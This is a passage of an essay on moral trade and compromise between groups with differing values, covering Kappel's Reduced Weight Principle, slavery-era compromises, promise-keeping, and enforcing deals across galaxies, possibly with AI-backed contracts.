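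On many moral views, a terrible thing is worse than a wonderful thing is good, so carrying out a few threats could cancel out most of the value of a universe full of successful trades. The danger is even greater on a view that sets separate limits on how much good and bad can count. A large enough civilisation might reach both limits, and if they were equal, the future would have no net value. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that preventing threats would be worth giving up a lot for, but they are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented them. They have not studied the subject closely, and little has been published on it, partly because writing about threats may prompt people to make them.

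This makes conciliation, which Ord would accept if reason could not resolve every dispute, look less safe as a fallback. Whether conciliation produces a good future depends on who has power and what they are allowed to do to each other.

### Kappel's case for compromise on principle

In all these deals people compromise because they get something in return. The philosopher Simon May has argued that this is the only kind of reason people have to compromise in politics. Suppose Jane has worked out which abortion law is best, after giving due weight to respect, inclusion and everything else that matters. May thinks that somebody disagreeing with her gives her no further moral reason to accept a different law. The disagreement might make her less sure of her view, but a law halfway between hers and her opponent's is no more certain to be right.

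Kappel accepts most of this but thinks May has missed something. Suppose Adele believes that an early fetus has no moral standing, and Betty believes that it has the same standing as an adult. They are equally thoughtful and know each other's arguments. Kappel thinks each should become less confident in her view, since at least one of them has made a mistake and neither can tell who. He then proposes the Reduced Weight Principle, under which people should give a moral consideration less weight as they become less confident that it is genuine.

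In an example with invented numbers, Adele's view about the fetus would give her 6 units of reason to prefer her own policy to a compromise if she were certain of it. Values she shares with Betty, such as reciprocity and including everyone, give her 4 units of reason to prefer the compromise. When she is 90 percent confident in her view about the fetus, it gives her 5.4 units, so she prefers her own policy. After she talks to Betty, her confidence falls to 60 percent and her view gives her only 3.6 units, so she prefers the compromise. She has learned nothing new in favour of the compromise, but the values she shares with Betty now count for relatively more.

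One might object that Adele has changed her mind rather than compromised. Kappel admits that the line is not sharp, but he points out that she still thinks her view of the fetus is probably right and would go back to her original policy if she could convince Betty. Decent people often seem to feel this way about a compromise. But the argument works only if Adele and Betty already share values that favour compromise, and if each thinks the other is about as likely to be right as she is. The majority might say that one unconvinced woman should hardly affect the confidence of billions. Nora could answer that many of those billions learned the theory from the same teachers, but she would probably still have to reduce her confidence by more than they reduced theirs.

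### Conflicts and questions

Kappel notes that people compromise about policies, not about their basic moral views. Adele and Betty might agree to allow abortion until the twelfth week, but neither would conclude that a fetus acquires moral standing at that point. In the same way, C and T can settle their conflict by dividing the galaxies without learning whether it is good to fill one with happy people.

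This may be all that people need if the deal affects only the parties to it, but deals often affect other people too. In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, the US Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and banned slavery in the western territories north of a set line. The compromise kept the peace between the states for a generation, but the enslaved people had no part in the bargain, and it did not make slavery any less wrong. Ord notes that a moral trade might be bad for people outside it, or bad by the standards of the correct moral theory. If C wanted its galaxy to contain slaves, T's satisfaction with its own nine galaxies would not justify the deal to those slaves.

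People who make a deal usually have a duty to keep it even if they come to dislike the terms, because they gave their word and the others have relied on it. They can do what they promised without believing that the terms are just or accepting the other side's theory. A promise may oblige someone to accept less than she thinks right, but it can hardly oblige her to help enslave a man who never agreed to it. As part of the Compromise of 1850, Congress required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke into a jail to free Joshua Glover, who had escaped from Missouri. Few people now think that the crowd should have respected the compromise.

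An exception for serious wrongs is hard to contain, because people who disagree about morality also disagree about which wrongs are serious. A total utilitarian might think it a serious wrong to leave a galaxy empty. Ord also points out that most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break a deal whenever that would do more good, if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not damage their reputation. Nora should consider this when she bargains with a majority of total utilitarians. A Kantian who thinks it always wrong to break a promise would be a more reliable partner.

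On Earth, people can guard against cheating by checking on each other every year, or by depositing money that they lose if they cheat. Neither would work well between galaxies. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, even travelling as signals at the speed of light. He concludes that it would be easiest to divide everything before anyone leaves. But the settlers' descendants would not have agreed to the division themselves. They might have their own moral reasons to respect it under an overlapping consensus, but under a mere truce they would have no reason to do so once they were strong enough to ignore it.

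Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that very advanced AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. C and T could then trust each other completely, and it would hardly matter whether their descendants felt obliged to keep the deal. But if those descendants discovered that the deal allowed something as bad as slavery, they could not stop it.
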